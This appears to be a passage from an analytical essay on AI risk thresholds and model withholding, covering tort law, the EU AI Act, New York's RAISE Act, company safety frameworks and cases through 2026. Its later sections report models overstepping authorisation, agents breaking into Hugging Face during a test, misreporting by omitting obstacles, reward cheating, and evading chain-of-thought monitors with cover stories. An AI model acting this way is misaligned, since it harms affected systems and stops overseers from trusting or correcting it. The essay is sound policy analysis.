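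The earlier *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, by contrast, allows the sale of some products that nobody can make safe. Its comment k calls them "unavoidably unsafe" and gives the example of the Pasteur vaccine for rabies, which could seriously injure patients. Selling the vaccine was justified because untreated rabies leads to a dreadful death, and a properly made vaccine with a proper warning was not defective. Neither the vaccine nor the toy gun has a safer design, but the law treats them differently because only the vaccine is extremely useful.

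That reasoning applies only partly to AI. A patient who accepts a vaccine receives the warning, takes the risk and gets the benefit, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would be bystanders who never saw a warning and may never have used the system.

For prescription drugs, section 6(c) of the newer *Restatement* comes closer to the general condition for withholding. It treats a drug's design as defective, without requiring proof of an alternative design, if the risks are so large compared with the benefits that no reasonable doctor who knew the facts would prescribe it to any class of patients. But a drug that helps even one class of patients passes, since doctors are supposed to keep it from everyone else. An AI developer would need comparably reliable gatekeepers to justify a release in the same way.

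The US Supreme Court considered the option of not selling a product in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). A generic painkiller had severely injured a patient, and federal law prevented its maker from changing the drug or its label. A lower court reasoned that the company could have complied with both federal and state law by taking the drug off the market. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because a company could avoid almost any conflict between federal and state law by not selling its product. The ruling left the patient without a remedy, but it concerned conflicting laws and didn't settle when a company ought to withdraw a product.

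Liability also comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe, and it may not cover the damage. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident but does not limit the harm. They recommend a similar cap for AI developers who obtain a safety certificate. Such a cap could encourage careful documentation, but it would also reduce the share of a catastrophic loss that a developer expects to pay.

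### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain practices outright. As adopted in 2024, it covers eight:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from a person's profile alone
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
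- inferring emotions at work or school
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

Several of these bans have exceptions, and improving a system's accuracy doesn't make a banned practice lawful.

Tail risk doesn't appear to be the reason for any of these bans. The legislators were mainly protecting dignity, equality and other rights from harm that such systems cause when they work as intended. The ban on manipulation applies if significant harm occurs or is "reasonably likely", which a 1 in 10,000 chance probably isn't. Under the rule on live identification, the risk of mass casualties is instead a reason to permit a system, since police may use it to prevent a terrorist attack.

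In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2023) criticised the proposed Act for concentrating on immediate risks and neglecting black swans that harm society as a whole. "Black swans" are Taleb's term for events that are hard to predict and have an extreme impact. The criticism still fits Article 5, but it is less fair to the final Act, which added a duty for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

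Other parts of the Act require a judgement about how much risk is acceptable but set no numerical limit. For uses the Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, Article 9(5) requires that the developer judge the residual risk "to be acceptable".

### The acceptance rule in the EU code of practice

Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter adds a rule for deciding whether to proceed. Signatories must set criteria in advance for when each systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria must include levels of capability, and signatories must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards.

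A signatory then goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must first make them acceptable, whether by adding safeguards, restricting the release, withholding the model or recalling it. It must meet this requirement even if no better design exists.

The code's weak point is that each signatory proposes its own limit and then judges whether it has met it, whereas HSE sets limits for the operators it regulates. The EU's AI Office can question the result, but the code contains no common figure to compare with the company's.

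### New York's deployment ban

The New York legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes that a model committed with little human involvement.

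The bill did not mention an alternative design. If a court had read "unreasonable" as a comparison of expected harm with benefit, the bill would have allowed the redesigned system in the running example, which has an expected loss of 20 and a benefit of 90. It would have forbidden the harsher version, which has an expected loss of 200, even if nobody knew how to improve it. The clause could therefore have covered the case that the alternative-design test misses.

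It would also have been difficult to obey, because a developer that believed its risk lay between 0.00001 and 0.005 could not have known whether release was legal. A court might have decided only after a disaster. Developers would have lacked the thousands of earlier cases that guide drivers and doctors, whose duties of care supporters could argue are equally vague.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the 2026 amendments removed the clause's ban before it could take effect. The law that applies from January 2027 requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which makes a dangerous release easier to detect but doesn't prohibit it.

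### Proposed thresholds for AI risk

Scholars have tried to supply the numbers these rules lack, or at least a method for setting them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a weak indicator of danger. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm, as HSE's limits do.

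They would like developers to set a risk threshold first and derive a capability threshold from it. Suppose a regulator decides that a release may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most 0.0005. Analysts think 20 people a year would attempt one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and that a model able to troubleshoot laboratory work would raise this to 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance of a successful attack would then rise by about 0.0018, which is over the limit, so the ability to troubleshoot becomes the capability threshold. A model that has it needs safeguards that stop at least 72% of the added risk. With 200 attackers instead of 20, the safeguards would have to stop 97%.

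Nobody knows the number of would-be attackers that precisely, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. They still see advantages in stating a risk threshold, because it discourages a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results and lets people check whether the safeguards for different dangers are equally strict. But it also rewards a company for producing a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues think governments have the most legitimacy to set the limits, because doing so means weighing harms against benefits on behalf of everyone.

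Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, worry more about the delay in waiting for good estimates. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, allow margins for uncertainty, and take into account what people could do without the model. Their definition of intolerable risk is much wider than most and includes large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons. They argue that a narrow focus on future catastrophes lets companies avoid responsibility for damage that builds up gradually.

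That concern is reasonable, but discrimination and catastrophe call for different tests. Regulators can measure discrimination in a system already in use and order its developer to correct it, but they can't wait for epidemics to happen before judging how often a model contributes to them. One list of intolerable risks can include both harms, as long as it doesn't imply that the same evidence is enough for each.

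Margins of safety can also block beneficial releases. In the running example, the break-even probability is 0.00045 and the redesigned system's estimated risk is 0.0001. A regulator who required the estimate to be at most a tenth of the break-even probability would forbid the release and give up an expected value of 70. A margin that large makes sense if developers' estimates are often ten times too low, but it is needlessly strict if they are usually within a factor of four.

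## How AI developers have decided: frameworks and cases

Neither the EU nor New York gives AI developers a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, so the companies decide by rules they wrote themselves. Those rules mostly require better safeguards and only occasionally require a halt. Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back or restricted several models over risks ranging from fake news to cyberattacks. The companies did not announce in any of the five cases below that no redesign could work.

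### Stop rules at the highest level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has worked out what they must be. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

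Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, has the clearest rule for when to stop development. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, the company stops developing it and limits access to a small number of experts. The word "uniquely" weakens the rule by limiting it to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already possible. Once a rival's model makes the same attack possible, the rule no longer requires Meta to stop.

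The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger, with no single top level overall. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case before release. The framework therefore requires safeguards, but a model stays unreleased if the company's own reviewers reject its safety case.

Under all three frameworks, a developer halts if its safeguards aren't good enough and resumes once they are, so withholding is temporary and its purpose is redesign. OpenAI reserves the right to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which resembles Anthropic's lead clause.

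Anthropic's chief executive has made a broader promise, that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In his November essay, Amodei argues that developers can change the chance of disaster rather than facing fixed odds, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes safe AI is possible nor why he would find out if it weren't. The objection is fair, because a company that has no catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, and whose models recognise tests, could go on believing in safety for a long time. Amodei also names no result that would change Anthropic's mind.

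### GPT-2: nine months in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several passable paragraphs on almost any subject, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, a few universities studied the model in partnership with OpenAI.

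OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months rather than redesign it. It used that time to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and to look for misuse of the smaller versions. It found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, releasing the full model added little risk. Two researchers at Brown University had already published their own copy, and in a Cornell survey readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already available.

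Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, treats GPT-2 as the first of many false alarms and points out that Amodei led the research team that built it. The model did turn out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI didn't know that in February 2019. Publishing the weights would have been irreversible, while delaying had little downside and produced information, so the delay was reasonable. GPT-2 was never much of a tail risk, though, because the harm OpenAI had in mind was a large number of small deceptions.

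### Claude Mythos Preview: defenders first

Anthropic had a better reason for caution in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to a group of large technology and security companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the preview generally available, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses.

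The restriction should have reduced the danger more than it reduced the benefit, because it shut out most potential attackers but let defenders start on repairs. Its success depends on how well Anthropic kept other people out. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

The same post quotes Amodei as writing in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By November the company was releasing updated versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. So although Anthropic never planned a general release of the preview itself, it held back that level of capability for only a few months.

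### GPT-6 Astra: released at the Critical level

OpenAI went further in September, releasing GPT-6 Astra despite it being the company's first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first to address vulnerabilities, and compares this to the restricted release of Mythos. But the head start was much shorter. Paying ChatGPT users were to get access "within days", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), and a company can't find and repair many flaws that quickly.

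OpenAI therefore had to rely mostly on changes to the product for protection. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported at the time that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The refusals don't protect against users who find a way around them or against theft of the weights.

OpenAI also worried about what the model might do without a malicious user. In the safety report published with Astra, it calls alignment, or training the model to behave as intended, its "primary lever" against this danger. It also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power. But OpenAI acknowledges in the report that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is worrying because monitoring is meant to catch failures of alignment, and both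 could fail together if a badly aligned model also hides its reasoning.

In Astra's case, the Critical level required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI judged for itself that it had met that requirement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved and replaced

Less than a month later, in late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

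Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, asked whether anyone would let a carmaker sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison fits most of the case, because the fault showed up in testing and engineers could try to repair it. He also described a possible tail risk, since AI agents increasingly work in large groups and a failure to respect limits could grow as they interact. But he noted that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

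Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, argued that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement held outside those tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model replaced GPT-6.1 Astra as a product, and Bloomberg links the two, saying that OpenAI scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. That doesn't confirm that GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of the shelved model. OpenAI may have started from another version, and the main comparisons in the GPT-6.2 safety report are with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra it had released. OpenAI also didn't withhold every 6.1 model. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from October 26, is a safety report on a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

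*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a more efficient model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI changed what both models refuse after finding that users could more easily talk them into dangerous answers.

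The result on obstacles is awkward, since honest reporting was one of the two things OpenAI had found lacking in GPT-6.1. The new model may still report more honestly than the shelved one. But scoring about as well as a model already on sale is little evidence of whether either should be on sale, particularly when the newer one can do more. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement, its category for models that can help build better AI. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve, so similar scores mean OpenAI's position is getting worse.

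### Anthropic's postponed launches

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was holding back models too. News accounts differ on how many. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, describes a pause in "the general release of new advanced artificial intelligence models". Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports only that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse. Tech Trenches also reports this narrower hold, and says it will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. The narrower version is more plausible, because Anthropic had released two updated models only three weeks earlier.

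Some of the confusion comes from a separate decision in the same essay, to push back the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Anthropic can't withhold a model it hasn't trained, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the model's release. The delay gives Anthropic time to protect its weights against theft and improve alignment, and the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), the company will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

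Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. The company set the original date, moved it, and will decide when to start. The post concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same objection applies more strongly to the postponed launches. Outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model, but they can't tell whether the reason was safety, cost or a product that wasn't ready.

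Amodei called the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly", yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. The rise doesn't show that withholding a system costs nothing, because a major index added the stock the same day, which forced some funds to buy it, and investors may have cared more about other news.

### The five decisions compared

| Model | Main concern | Tail or ordinary unreliability | Redesign or safeguard tried | Who had access meanwhile | How long |
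|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Mass-produced fake text | Neither; many small harms from misuse | A detector for its text | The public, to smaller versions; a few universities | Temporary, nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | Tail | Access for defenders, while Anthropic worked on safeguards | Selected companies and maintainers of critical software | No general release planned for the preview; a few months for similar models |
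| GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Tail | Refusals and monitoring | Selected organisations, then paying users; testers for the full cyber functions | Days for the model; no fixed end for the cyber restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised actions and unreliable reports | Mainly unreliability, with a possible tail | Stronger safeguards for the line | No public release | Permanent for this version; replaced after seven weeks |
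| Anthropic's postponed models | Misuse | Probably tail, but not specified | Better misuse classifiers | No general release | Temporary, until safeguards improve |

OpenAI permanently abandoned one version, but over a fault it expected to avoid in the next. The decisions about catastrophic misuse were all temporary or partial. This fits the companies' frameworks, and it may also reflect their commercial interests, since a restricted or delayed model can still earn money. Employees discuss permanently withholding a model over a tail risk, but no company has announced such a decision.

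### The employees who doubt that some models can be released

Mills (2026) reported on that discussion for Axios on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some sources think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

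The sources said that developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round safety restrictions. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. If that continues, a redesign could seem to work because the model has learned what its monitors want to see.

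Anonymous testimony like this is hard to weigh. Readers can't tell how many of the sources have worked with the models, or how typical they are of the staff. Alarmed people also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The article's headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", is stronger than its text, in which the sources disagree about whether anyone can fix the problem. But OpenAI's own safety reports support part of the argument, since they show Astra becoming harder to monitor from one release to the next.

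An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes what the employees said about the models.

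To justify withholding a model now, the employees don't need to rule out redesigns that nobody has invented yet. They would need to do that only to justify withholding it permanently.

Some of Mills's sources favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies permanently. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes giving outsiders limited access through business, scientific and mathematical products. The companies have already published results from models they haven't released. An Anthropic mathematician presented a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI has published proofs of hundreds of other results. Publishing results without releasing the model works well for mathematics, because other people can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, and a proof can rarely hurt anyone. It would work less well for a newly designed virus or a large computer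 program, where a hidden flaw could be dangerous.

### The danger of keeping a model inside

Anthropic's reply identifies the main weakness of keeping a model internal, which is that the company's staff still test and use it. The best-known accident of 2026 happened this way in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Mills, the models responsible were unreleased, so withholding them from the public did not protect Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training.

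In the running example, withholding has so far had a value of 0, as if a withheld system did nothing. In the harsher version, the redesigned system has a benefit of 90 and a 0.001 chance of catastrophe. Suppose 20 of the benefit and 0.0003 of the risk come from the developer's own use.

| Option | Benefit | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 90 | 200 | −110 |
| Withhold, but keep using internally | 20 | 60 | −40 |
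| Full withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the system for internal use only is better than releasing it here, but switching it off is better still. Leaving that last option out of the comparison can also make a bad release look good. If a further redesign cut the total risk to 0.0006 and left the internal risk unchanged, release would be worth 90 − 120 = −30. A developer who assumes the system will be used internally either way would then release it, because −30 is better than the −40 from internal use alone, although both are worse than switching it off.

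Internal use can also make the next model more dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as a year earlier. Tech Trenches reports that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, though METR found some of the evidence very hard to interpret. If that estimate is roughly right, a company that withholds its best model but lets researchers use it to build the next one needs better safeguards and has less time to develop them.

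If a developer withholds a model completely, researchers can't study it. A narrower rule would allow safety research and forbid other uses. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period works this way, since it exempts alignment, security and safety work. But the company decides which work is exempt, and some work serves both safety and other purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

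Developers can also make internal use safer. After its latest pause, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only once it had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. This removes a route to outside systems instead of relying on a monitor to notice when a model uses it, much as Kletz advised chemical companies to get rid of hazardous stocks instead of guarding them. The protection lasts only while the model is isolated, and many of the uses that make a model valuable to its developer, such as running experiments or writing code that other machines will execute, eventually connect it to outside systems.
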